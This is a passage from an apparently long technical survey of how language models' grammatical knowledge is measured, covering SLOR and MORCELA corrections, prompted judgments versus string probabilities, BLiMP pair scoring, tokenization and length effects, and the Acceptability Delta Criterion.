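The ungrammatical sentence has the higher raw probability, and dividing by length doesn't change the order because the sentences are equally long. SLOR reverses the order. In the grammatical sentence, context makes each word about 7.4 (e²) times as probable, on geometric average, as its frequency alone would. In the ungrammatical sentence, the factor is about 1.6. A SLOR cutoff of 1 would classify both sentences correctly.

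Calculating SLOR requires the frequency of each word in the model's training text, which many developers don't release. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", instead used Wikipedia word counts for GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models. If a word is much rarer in Wikipedia than in the training text, sentences containing it will tend to score too high.

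SLOR still needs a cutoff, which its formula does not supply, so Warstadt and colleagues used CoLA's labels to choose one. They divided the test set into ten parts, found the cutoff that worked best on nine, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They found SLOR slightly worse overall than another of Lau and colleagues' measures, which scores a sentence by its most unexpected word after allowing for the word's frequency. The LSTM language model's MCCs of 0.253 and 0.238 in the earlier table come from that measure.

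These scores are low, though only the best trained classifier did better on sentences from new publications. The scores barely differ between familiar and new publications because the method learns only one number, the cutoff, from the training sentences. This also makes the method less open to the objection that the test has taught the model its grammar, but the objection still has some force because someone must look at labels to choose the cutoff.

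The AUC needs no cutoff, but the results are not much better. On CoLA, Wang and colleagues found AUCs of 0.62 to 0.70 for mean log-probability, below the probe's for all six models. The two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, had nearly the same AUC, as did the two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion. By the same rough conversion, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to an MCC of about 0.27, hardly more than the LSTM achieved in 2018.

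In their paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues tried several transformations of two models' probabilities. Mean log-probability and SLOR worked best, but no AUC was above 0.75, even though the same models got about 80% of minimal pairs right. The scores of acceptable and unacceptable sentences overlap heavily, mostly because sentences differ in meaning as well as grammaticality.

### Fitting the correction to each model

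SLOR has done better at predicting graded ratings than at producing verdicts, and it was the best of the measures Lau and colleagues tried. But its success varies. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that it did not work well with the models tested there. Lappin reports that when Lau and colleagues later tried BERT and a similar model, XLNet, the best correction was one that allows only for length:

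PenLP(s) = log P(s) ÷ [(5 + |s|) ÷ 6]^0.8

The models' PenLP scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.70 to 0.74. Doubling a sentence from six words to twelve doubles the divisor in SLOR, but raises the divisor in PenLP only from about 1.6 to 2.3. So the better models seemed to need a weaker correction for length and none for word frequency.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested this idea directly. SLOR subtracts the whole of the unigram log-probability and divides by the whole length, whatever the model. Their measure, MORCELA (Magnitude-Optimized Regression for Controlling Effects on Linguistic Acceptability), has two adjustable numbers:

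MORCELA(s) = [p − βu + γ] ÷ ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability, u is its unigram log-probability and ℓ is its length in tokens. If β is 1 and γ is 0, the formula is SLOR. A β below 1 reduces the correction for word frequency. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones, because γ is divided by ℓ.

To find the two numbers, the researchers fit an ordinary linear regression to people's ratings:

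rating ≈ a(p/ℓ) + b(u/ℓ) + c(1/ℓ) + d

Factoring out a gives a × [p + (b/a)u + c/a] ÷ ℓ + d, so β = −b/a and γ = c/a. They estimated β and γ separately for each model in the OPT family and in Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. For OPT, they estimated word frequencies from 100,000 sequences generated by the largest OPT model they tested. The ratings covered 1,450 sentences from Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida's study of *Linguistic Inquiry*. The researchers always measured the correlation on sentences they had left out of the fitting.

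MORCELA predicted the ratings better than SLOR for every model. The correlation improved most, by 0.17, for the two biggest Pythia models. When the researchers split the human judges into two random groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.860, which is roughly the highest a model could be expected to reach. The 0.17 improvement closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.860, which implies a rise from about 0.49 to about 0.66.

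Every fitted β was below 1 and every fitted γ was positive, which means that SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. Models that predicted human ratings better had a lower β and a higher γ. Among the Pythia models, the lowest β was about 0.6, and γ ranged from about 8 to 12.

Suppose β is 0.7 and γ is 10. The grammatical sentence in the earlier example then scores (−40 + 36.4 + 10) ÷ 6, or about 1.07, and the ungrammatical one scores (−30 + 23.1 + 10) ÷ 6, or about 0.52. The order is the same as with SLOR, but the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.55 because the correction for rare words is smaller. γ affects the comparison only when the sentences differ in length. It adds about 1.67 to the score of a six-token sentence but only 0.83 to that of a twelve-token sentence. Short sentences probably need the larger correction because the first few words, which have little context to make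 them predictable, make up a larger share of the sentence.

The length adjustment mattered more. Changing γ alone brought most of the improvement that came from changing both, and all of it for the smallest Pythia models, while changing β alone brought little or none. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the fall in β to larger models' ability to predict rare words from context. The name of a chemical is rare in general but not in a chemistry article, and a model that has learned this needs less correction for the word's rarity.

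Because SLOR's error grows with the size of the model, a ranking based on SLOR understates how much larger models have improved. MORCELA fixes this, but it needs human ratings as well as the language model and word counts. Its two fitted numbers, β and γ, can't add knowledge of syntax to a model, but they do depend on the sentences used to fit them. Those sentences came from pairs matched for plausibility, which removes one of the main reasons why probability and acceptability differ, so the same β and γ might work less well on a mixed collection like CoLA. A better score for ranking sentences also doesn't provide a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

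### Asking the model

Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable requires no cutoff and resembles how linguists ask people for judgments. The tester puts the sentence in a prompt such as "Is the following sentence acceptable in English?" and reads the answer or, if the model's probabilities are available, compares the probabilities of the possible answers. Li and Kim point out that this method assumes the model can both distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones and answer questions about them.

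In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showed that models often did worse when asked for judgments than their string probabilities would suggest, so a tester who relied on prompts would underestimate them. In 2024, Hu and Michael Frank found that the gap was smaller for larger models. They attributed the gap to the extra demands of prompting, which requires a model to understand the question and the answer format before it can apply its knowledge of grammar.

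By 2025 the largest models had overcome this. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 pairs from BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry*. They used eight prompts, some showing both sentences and asking for a choice, others asking about one sentence at a time. Models with 70 billion or more parameters did better when prompted, while smaller models did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences.

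Prompting can also produce good graded ratings. Lappin describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026), who collected recent online sentences, damaged some of them by machine translation, and asked people and models to rate them. When the sentences were shown without a picture, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's, and those of two open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.84 and 0.88. Length-corrected log-probabilities from the open models had correlations of 0.72 to 0.79. One model, LLaVA-1.5, reached only 0.39 when prompted, although its log-probabilities did about as well as the others'. Its developers had not trained it to follow prompts, so its low score reflects the prompting method more than its knowledge of English.

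Yes-or-no questions about single sentences are the least reliable kind of prompt. In preliminary tests for *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to say yes when they saw one sentence at a time. The researchers avoided this bias by always showing both sentences of a pair. The bias is also part of a published dispute over how to test models.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak 2026) compares yes-or-no questions with forced choice in 17 open models. Its 282 pairs concern emphasis rather than syntax. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a better answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". For small models, string probability beat both kinds of prompt. In larger models, forced choice was much more accurate, reaching 95.3% in the best case, and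 generally did better than yes-or-no questions. When Pasternak replaced capitals, italics and other marks of emphasis with random strings of symbols, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell to about chance.

His scoring rule was lenient, too. A model got an item right if

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.8 for the bad one, with the rest going to "No". The rule counts this as correct because 0.9 × 0.2 is greater than 0.8 × 0.1. But "Yes" is the more probable answer for both sentences, so on CoLA the model would get the bad one wrong. Comparing two sentences cancels out a general tendency to say yes, which is sensible for measuring whether a model is sensitive to a contrast. It also means that the yes-or-no results, which are already weak, overstate how well the models would judge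 each sentence by itself. Pasternak acknowledges that better-worded questions might help.

Forced choice is easier partly because the second sentence shows what the question is about. Scheinberg and colleagues found that telling the model which rule to consider helps further. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes", which is acceptable, and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes", which is not. The model paraphrased both, decided that both were grammatical, and chose the unacceptable one as clearer. Its paraphrases had lost the relevant difference, whether "only" is in a position that permits "ever".

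They then had a strong model write a short explanation of each grammatical rule, and put the relevant explanation in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's average to 90.2% on the BLiMP paradigms where it had scored lowest, compared with 75.8% when the explanation was of an irrelevant rule. Giving it all the explanations together barely helped (77.8%). The models could evidently apply a rule once someone had picked it out for them, but were bad at working out which rule was relevant, as they must on CoLA. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5.4's high scores on PoSH-Bench without any such explanations suggest that newer models need much less help.

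### Whether models can introspect about their grammar

Linguists assume that a person's judgments about sentences draw on the same knowledge the person uses to speak. Song and colleagues found reasons to doubt that a language model's prompted judgments similarly draw on the knowledge behind its string probabilities. If they did, prompting would be a convenient way to study that knowledge.

Prompts and string probabilities both gave accurate results in their experiment, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, was only about 0.25. If both methods were right on 90% of pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that the second method also got wrong only about a third of the pairs that the first got wrong.

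Low agreement doesn't rule out introspection, because a model might have imperfect access to its own probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore asked whether a model's prompted answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how strongly each model favored one sentence over the other, both by string probability and when prompted. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own string-probability preferences and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo (an open model) that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The researchers used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, so that differences between models could appear.

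A model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of nearly identical models. The correlations were never above 0.25, even within one model. Similar models matched each other better than dissimilar ones, so the prompted answers contained some information about linguistic knowledge, but the researchers found no sign that a model had special access to its own linguistic knowledge. The result was the same for the largest models alone, and when the researchers replaced grammar with the simpler task of choosing the more likely next word.

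Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had reached a more positive conclusion about introspection in general. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of the output, and found that each model predicted itself better than another model trained on the same facts could. Song and colleagues object that the models may have differed in many other ways that would give each an advantage in predicting itself. They also note that Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, while a linguist who prompts an ordinary model does not. Binder and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage in some cases, including predicting whether a hint would sway the model's answer, and their models failed to predict several properties of longer responses.

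Song and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat prompted judgments as a direct measure of the knowledge a model uses to produce sentences. Pasternak accepts that this may be true but argues that the judgments still have some value. A language model has to interpret input as well as generate output, and it may use different knowledge for each. On this view, prompts test something like comprehension, and string probabilities test something like production. He also points out that Song and colleagues failed to find introspection but did not show that there is none. They acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently.

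Pasternak's results fit the idea that the two methods measure different things. Some of the larger models did much better with forced choice than with string probability, and this advantage was more common when he used the random symbols. A model is very unlikely to write such symbols unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of both sentences, but it can still interpret them when they appear in a question. The same could apply to many of the sentences in CoLA, which linguists invented and hardly anyone would write, although Pasternak tested only emphasis. For commercial models whose developers don't release string probabilities, prompted judgments are often the only evidence. The low correlations that Song and colleagues found mean that researchers can't infer the missing probabilities from those judgments.

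## Scoring a model on minimal pairs

To score a model on minimal pairs, a tester only has to find out which of two sentences gets the higher score, so there is no need for a cutoff. For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues compared string probabilities, and most later researchers have done the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split both sentences into tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into words and pieces of words. Put a beginning-of-text marker in front, so that the first word also gets a probability.
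2. Run each sentence through the model and record the log-probability of every token given the tokens before it.
3. Add up the log-probabilities for each sentence, leaving out the marker.
4. Count the pair as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Pair accuracy is the share of correct pairs.

The table applies this to a BLiMP pair with invented log-probabilities, treating each word as one token.

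| Token | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| These | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| casseroles | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| disgust / disgusts | −9.0 | −10.5 |
| Kayla | −11.0 | −10.8 |
| . | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Total | −39.4 | −40.8 |

The acceptable sentence wins by 1.4, which makes it about four times as probable (e^1.4). "These" and "casseroles" have no effect on the result, because a causal model predicts each token only from what comes before it and the two sentences begin alike. If the sentences have n tokens each and first differ at token k, then

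log P(a) − log P(b) = Σ [log P(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) − log P(bᵢ | b₁ … bᵢ₋₁)], for i from k to n

The verb contributes 1.5 to this difference, "Kayla" −0.2 and the full stop 0.1. Words after the error can reverse the result. If "Kayla" had a log-probability of −9.2 after "disgusts", the unacceptable sentence's total would be −39.2 and the pair would count as wrong, even though the model gave the correct verb the higher probability.

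To avoid this, a tester can compare only the probabilities of "disgust" and "disgusts" after "These casseroles", as Linzen and colleagues did for agreement. In other pairs, the sentences differ early and share the word that reveals the error, as in "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". The tester can then compare the probability of "ever" after each beginning, which also keeps the frequencies of "only" and "even" from affecting the result.

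Warstadt and colleagues tried these alternatives on the parts of BLiMP that allow them. All the methods gave similar accuracies when averaged over many paradigms, but some individual results changed. Transformer-XL, a network trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on binding and number agreement when they scored whole sentences, so the ends of the sentences must often have outweighed a correct preference at the critical word. GPT-2, however, did better on binding with whole sentences. A surprising result on one paradigm is therefore worth checking at the critical word.

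### When the sentences differ in length

BLiMP's designers matched sentences by vocabulary entries, but a model's tokenizer may still divide them into different numbers of tokens. It might keep "disgust" whole and split "disgusts" into "disgust" and "s". This is harmless in principle because, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) explains, different tokenizations divide the same total probability differently among the parts of a sentence.

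In real models, tokenization can change a string's probability. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates the effect of the tokenizer having a single token for a string. The average log-probability was −7.72 with such a token and −10.60 without, so lacking one made a string roughly 17 times less probable. The bias did not appear to shrink during training, even in the largest models tested. The difference of 2.88 is twice the winning margin in the casserole example. A model could therefore get a pair right without knowing anything about agreement if the tokenizer splits only the unacceptable verb, or get it wrong despite knowing the rule if the tokenizer splits only the acceptable one.

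Extra words cause a larger problem, because each one usually lowers the total log-probability. Suppose the acceptable sentence "The bureaucrat was bribed deliberately" has six tokens and a log-probability of −36, and the unacceptable "The bureaucrat bribes deliberately" has five tokens and a log-probability of −33. The unacceptable sentence has the higher total but the lower average per token (−6.6, compared with −6.0).

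Averaging can also introduce the opposite error. Adding a token raises a sentence's average score whenever the token is more predictable than the sentence's average token, as many function words are. An unnecessary "of" or "that" can make a sentence unacceptable and still raise its score.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, measured both effects. Their benchmark, ZhoBLiMP, has about 35,000 pairs and deliberately allows the two sentences in a pair to differ in length. The table gives the pair accuracy of one of their models (160 million parameters) under four scores. PenLP is the milder length correction that Lau and colleagues used with BERT.

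| Score | Equal length | Acceptable sentence longer | Acceptable sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 88.2% | 60.8% | 95.6% |
| Average per token | 88.2% | 96.8% | 66.2% |
| PenLP | 88.2% | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| Total ÷ √length | 88.2% | 81.6% | 87.6% |

The first column is constant because dividing two totals by the same number doesn't change their order. In the other columns, the same model seems excellent or poor depending on the score. Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the total by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1; the last row uses 0.5, which is the square root of the length. This removes most of the bias, and PenLP removes at least as much. Across three models with different tokenizers, average overall accuracy was 85.5% with PenLP, 85.3% with the square root, 83.4% with the total and 82.6% with the average per token.

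Liu and colleagues treat a score as unbiased if accuracy is the same for all three groups of pairs. That assumes the groups are equally difficult, which nobody has shown. Phenomena such as ellipsis nearly always change a sentence's length and may be harder. Still, a gap of 35 points that reverses when a different score is used can hardly be due to grammar.

Normalization lowers accuracy on BLiMP, where the sentences in each pair are nearly equal in length. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, tested six versions of large open models on it. Averaging per token lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points, and PenLP lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5. The best scoring method therefore depends on the benchmark, and a tester who tries several and reports only the highest result will overstate what the model knows. Reporting results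 separately for pairs of equal and unequal length avoids having to choose a method.

### Scoring masked models

For a masked model such as BERT, the tester compares pseudo-log-likelihoods instead of string probabilities. The shared words before the verb no longer cancel out, because the model predicts a word such as "casseroles" partly from the verb that follows. Every token in the sentence can therefore affect the result.

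Kauf and Ivanova compared two ways of scoring words that are split into pieces, such as "souvenir". Their correction hides the target piece and the later pieces of the word, while a stricter alternative hides the whole word every time. The table shows which pieces the model can see when it predicts each one, with invented log-probabilities.

| Piece to predict | Original method | Corrected method | Whole word hidden |
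|---|---|---|---|
| so | sees "uven", "ir": −1.5 | sees neither: −9.0 | sees neither: −9.0 |
| uven | sees "so", "ir": −0.1 | sees "so": −1.5 | sees neither: −8.0 |
| ir | sees "so", "uven": −0.1 | sees "so", "uven": −0.1 | sees neither: −7.0 |
| Total | −1.7 | −10.6 | −24.0 |

The original method overestimates the word's probability, while hiding the whole word underestimates it because the model must guess the end without knowing the beginning. The corrected method applies the chain rule within the word, multiplying the probability of "so" by that of "uven" given "so" and that of "ir" given both. Of the three methods, this comes closest to the probability of the word in its context. It still reveals to the model that the word has three pieces, which Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge as a limitation.

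They tested the methods on 782 pairs of simple sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". With the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores, although longer sentences should generally be less probable. With the corrected method, longer sentences tended to get worse scores, as expected, and the scores agreed much better with GPT-2's. The choice of method matters less on BLiMP, since the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. The larger version of RoBERTa scored 86.5% with the original method, 87.5% with the correction and 85.9% with whole words hidden.

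Masked models have done well on BLiMP. Salazar and colleagues reported that they scored about 10 points higher than GPT-2 on islands and polarity items, and attributed this to the lack of a left-to-right bias. Their explanation is plausible for a pair like "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" and "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?", where a left-to-right model has to predict "cure" without using the words that follow.

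### BLiMP scores from 2019 to 2026

The 2019 results, from the BLiMP paper by Warstadt and colleagues, show which phenomena were hard for early models. The last column gives the accuracy of individual crowd workers.

| | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 61.2% | 69.8% | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 70.0% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3% | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
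| Argument structure | 71.9% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Polarity items | 45.5% | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | 53.5% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Island effects | 57.2% | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

GPT-2 matched people on agreement and was furthest behind them on quantifiers and islands. But its accuracy on agreement was 22 points lower when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

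Warstadt and colleagues suspected that the amount of training text mattered most. Transformer-XL and the LSTM have different architectures but were trained on similar amounts of Wikipedia text, and their overall scores were almost equal. GPT-2 was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, and its scores hardly differed between versions with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers extrapolated from smaller training sets and estimated that the LSTM and Transformer-XL would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to reach human accuracy on the hardest phenomena.

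Results from later models have not supported that emphasis on quantity. The table combines scores that Bazin and colleagues collected for small models with those that Ide and colleagues measured for large ones, all obtained without prompting the models.

| Model | Type | Training text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, retrained | causal | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | masked | 10 million words | 80% |
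| GPT-BERT | both | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | both | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | causal | web-scale | 79.6% |
| Qwen2, 57 billion parameters | causal | web-scale | 80.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | causal | web-scale | 82.5% |

GPT-BERT, which trains on both next-word prediction and filling in blanks, matches the original GPT-2 with less than a hundredth of the text, so the design of the model and its training task evidently matter a lot. GPT-BERT did have some help that a child lacks, since small models like these typically go through their training text several times, and only about 10% of GPT-BERT's text was speech to children. The content may not matter much for BLiMP, however, since GPT-2 models got the same score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversations with children or of Wikipedia.

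More surprisingly, the large models of 2024 score about the same as GPT-2 did in 2019. Ide and colleagues compressed the models to fit on one graphics card, which may have reduced their accuracy. Even so, the compressed Qwen2 scored 89.0% on Yes-or-No questions, so its string probabilities must understate its ability to detect the contrasts.

### Comparing against an n-gram model

Guessing would yield a score of 50%, but a model that has learned only which words tend to appear together can do much better. Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, scored several models on 2,365 pairs from LI-Adger, the varied collection of linguists' examples. A trigram model, which uses only three words at a time, got 67.1% right by raw probability and 75.3% with SLOR, which corrects for length and word frequency. The best BERT model without extra training on acceptability got 87.1%.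 Its lead of about 12 points over the trigram model's SLOR score is a better estimate of what it had learned beyond short word sequences than its lead of about 37 points over guessing.

An n-gram baseline is most useful for individual paradigms. In BLiMP, a model can score "Ron saw that man" above "Ron saw that men" just because "that man" is the more common pair of words. Inserting an adjective, as in "that nice man", lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average and that of the neural models by only 3 to 5. The neural models had therefore learned something about agreement that did not depend on the words being next to each other.

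The baseline can also fall below 50%. The 5-gram model got 36.9% of the ellipsis pairs right, because local word patterns often favour the wrong sentence. A neural model that scores 60% on such a phenomenon has done so despite a misleading cue, whereas 90% is a poor score on a paradigm where the 5-gram model gets 100%.

Ideally, the n-gram model and the model under test should be trained on the same text. If the neural model has the larger corpus, some of its lead might come from having seen more words. In the BLiMP paper, the LSTM was trained on far less text than the 5-gram model (83 million tokens versus 3.1 billion words), which makes its 8.6-point lead more impressive.

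### Asking the model to choose

Ide and colleagues compared nine ways of scoring a pair, using Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen2 on BLiMP. They tested each model both in its basic form and in an "instruct" version with further training to follow instructions. Four of the methods show the main differences:

- **String probability:** compare the total log-probabilities of the two sentences.
- **Probability in a template:** do the same after placing "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence.
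- **A or B:** show both sentences in random order and make the model answer with a letter.
- **Yes or No:** ask about each sentence separately and choose the one for which "Yes" is more probable relative to "No".

They wrote five wordings for each method that uses a template or prompt, and averaged the results.

| BLiMP accuracy | String probability | In a template | A or B | Yes or No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
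| Llama 3 | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2 | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The template helped every model, though it helped Qwen2 Instruct only slightly. It adds the same words to both sentences, so those words cancel out, but it changes the context in which the model predicts the rest. A model presumably assigns a higher probability to an odd but well-formed sentence after a statement about grammar than at the start of a document.

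A prompted score can depend heavily on something other than grammar. The instruct version of Llama 3 scored 15 points higher than the base version on Yes-or-No questions, but 2.5 points lower by string probability. Instruction training is unlikely to have taught the model much English syntax, so most of the 15-point gain probably reflects a better ability to answer the question.

With the A-or-B method, models tend to prefer particular letters. Mixtral answered "A" 70% of the time, although the acceptable sentence was equally likely to be A or B. Yes-or-No questions avoid this problem and were also the least sensitive to differences in token count.

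Pasternak found the opposite in his study of emphasis, where forced choice generally beat Yes-or-No questions in larger models. His scoring rule is equivalent to Ide and colleagues', since both select the sentence with the higher ratio of "Yes" to "No", so the disagreement must come from the models, the prompts or the kind of contrast. Neither type of question is better in general.

Ide and colleagues raised Qwen2's accuracy to 90.2% by taking a majority vote among five sets of judgments, some from the template and some from Yes-or-No questions. They report this as 1.6 points above humans. They describe their human figure of 88.6% as a majority vote, but it is the accuracy of individual workers. The workers' majority vote was right on 96.4% of pairs, which is the closer comparison because Qwen2's score also comes from a majority vote.

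All the methods did poorly when the unacceptable sentence rearranged the words of the acceptable one, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?". Accuracy, averaged over the models and the two best methods, was 71.6% on such paradigms and 87.9% on the others. The gap was smaller for people, who scored 83.1% and 89.7%. Ide and colleagues suggest that the models are insensitive to word order. But the second sentence in the example is also an island violation, and islands are hard for models anyway, so the comparison does not isolate word order.

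*Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, along with the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It used the *Linguistic Inquiry* examples that Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida had tested on people, 1,184 pairs illustrating 148 contrasts. Each model judged every pair 50 times in separate sessions. Liu and Reiter repeated the experiment with three prompts, one asking the model to act as a linguist and two addressing it as an ordinary participant.

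People chose the same sentence as the linguist about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. The prompts made little difference. Every model did worst on binding. One difficult pair was "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" and the same sentence with "herself". Jack wants the permission, so "himself" is right, but "Sally" is closer to the pronoun.

The results for individual phenomena are based on few examples. Binding has seven contrasts, quantifiers three and subject-verb agreement one. Another 49 contrasts fit none of BLiMP's categories. Liu and Reiter had no string probabilities to compare, so they couldn't tell whether prompting helped.

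They also compared how accuracy was distributed across phenomena for people and for models. Llama 4 Maverick's distribution was closest to people's and Claude's was furthest away, largely because Claude was almost always right. A model can therefore score worse on this measure by agreeing with linguists more consistently than ordinary speakers do. Whether that should count against the model depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of the rules or similarity to human judgments.

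### Whether the size of the margin should count

Pair accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a model gets full credit even when it only slightly prefers the acceptable sentence, a preference that may come from word frequency or tokenization. A larger margin is not always more trustworthy, though. Of the four models in the BLiMP paper, only GPT-2 became steadily more accurate as its margins grew.

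Vázquez Martínez's Acceptability Delta Criterion requires the margin to match people's. He first puts the model's scores and the human ratings on a common scale:

z = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average and standard deviation cover every sentence in LI-Adger. For each pair, Δh is the standardized human rating of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one, and Δm is the same difference for the model. The model passes if

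- Δh and Δm have the same sign, and
- |Δh − Δm| < δ

The tolerance δ is 0.5 standard deviations in the strict version. People rated "John tried to win" at 1.45 and "John tried himself to win" at −0.87, so Δh is 2.32. The trigram model's Δm was 0.63. It ranked the sentences correctly but failed the criterion, because its margin was 1.69 smaller than the human margin, a difference greater than δ.

The table shows how the models did on the 2,365 pairs.

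| Model | Pair accuracy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, cased, fine-tuned on CoLA | 93.6% | 30.7% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| BERT large, uncased, not fine-tuned | 86.6% | 37.8% | 65.8% | 85.9% |
| Trigram model with SLOR | 75.3% | 30.1% | 52.0% | 74.4% |

The BERT model that scored 94% fell to 31%. The paper's abstract describes a fall from 94% to 38%, but the 38% is a different model's score. With a tolerance of 5, the criterion requires little more than ranking the two sentences in the right order, and scores return almost to pair accuracy. The remaining difference comes from pairs on which people disagreed with the linguist.

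The fine-tuned model had little chance of doing well because it was trained on CoLA to give yes-or-no verdicts. It was nearly always more than 90% confident, so its standardized scores cluster around 0.73 and −1.40, and its margin for a pair is usually close to either 0 or 2.1. However well it has learned the rule, it cannot match the human margin on a pair where that margin is 1.

Standardizing string probabilities creates a similar difficulty, because the standard deviation covers sentences of different lengths and topics, which affect probability far more than they affect human ratings. Suppose a model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 15. To pass on "John tried to win", the model would need a margin of at least 1.82 × 15, or about 27, which would make the acceptable sentence hundreds of billions of times more probable than the other. If the collection contained only sentences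 of similar length, the standard deviation would be smaller and the same model might pass with the same probabilities.

The requirement that the signs match is too strict when people see almost no difference between the sentences. They rated "Sarah counted the change accurately" only 0.02 above "Sarah accurately counted the change". The trigram model's margin was −0.16, well within the tolerance, but the model fails because the sign is wrong. Another group of people might well have rated the second sentence higher too.

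Vázquez Martínez does not report how often a second group of people would pass, so it is unclear how far below human performance 38% is. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues later found that human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations among versions of the same sentence type, which gives a rough lower limit on the human pass rate. If all of this variation were error in the ratings, the margins of two groups would typically differ by about 0.58 (0.288 × 2) and would fall within 0.5 of each other on about 61% of pairs. Some of the variation must come from the different words in each version, so the true pass rate is probably higher.

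The strict criterion also separates good models from simple ones less well than pair accuracy does. Vázquez Martínez introduced it partly because a trigram model could get three-quarters of the pairs right, but the best BERT model leads the trigram model by 18 points in pair accuracy and by only 8 under the strict criterion.

Correlating the model's margins with people's across all pairs is a fairer test of whether they match, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either. Vázquez Martínez also reports these correlations, which were 0.38 to 0.39 for the BERT models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' correlations were only about 0.01 higher than the trigram model's with SLOR. So he was right that BERT often ranked two sentences correctly without reflecting how strongly people preferred one to the other, but the fall from 94% to 38% greatly exaggerates the failure.

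## What a score shows about grammatical knowledge

A language model can do well on minimal pairs but badly on the same sentences judged individually. When Wang and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama on BLiMP, the acceptable sentence had the higher average log-probability per token in 79% of the pairs. When they pooled the sentences and compared each acceptable one with every unacceptable one, the acceptable sentence scored higher in only 61% of the comparisons, an AUC of 0.61. Some researchers take high accuracy on minimal pairs as evidence that models learn grammar, while others take poor separation of pooled sentences as evidence that they don't.

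### The dispute over prompts and pairs

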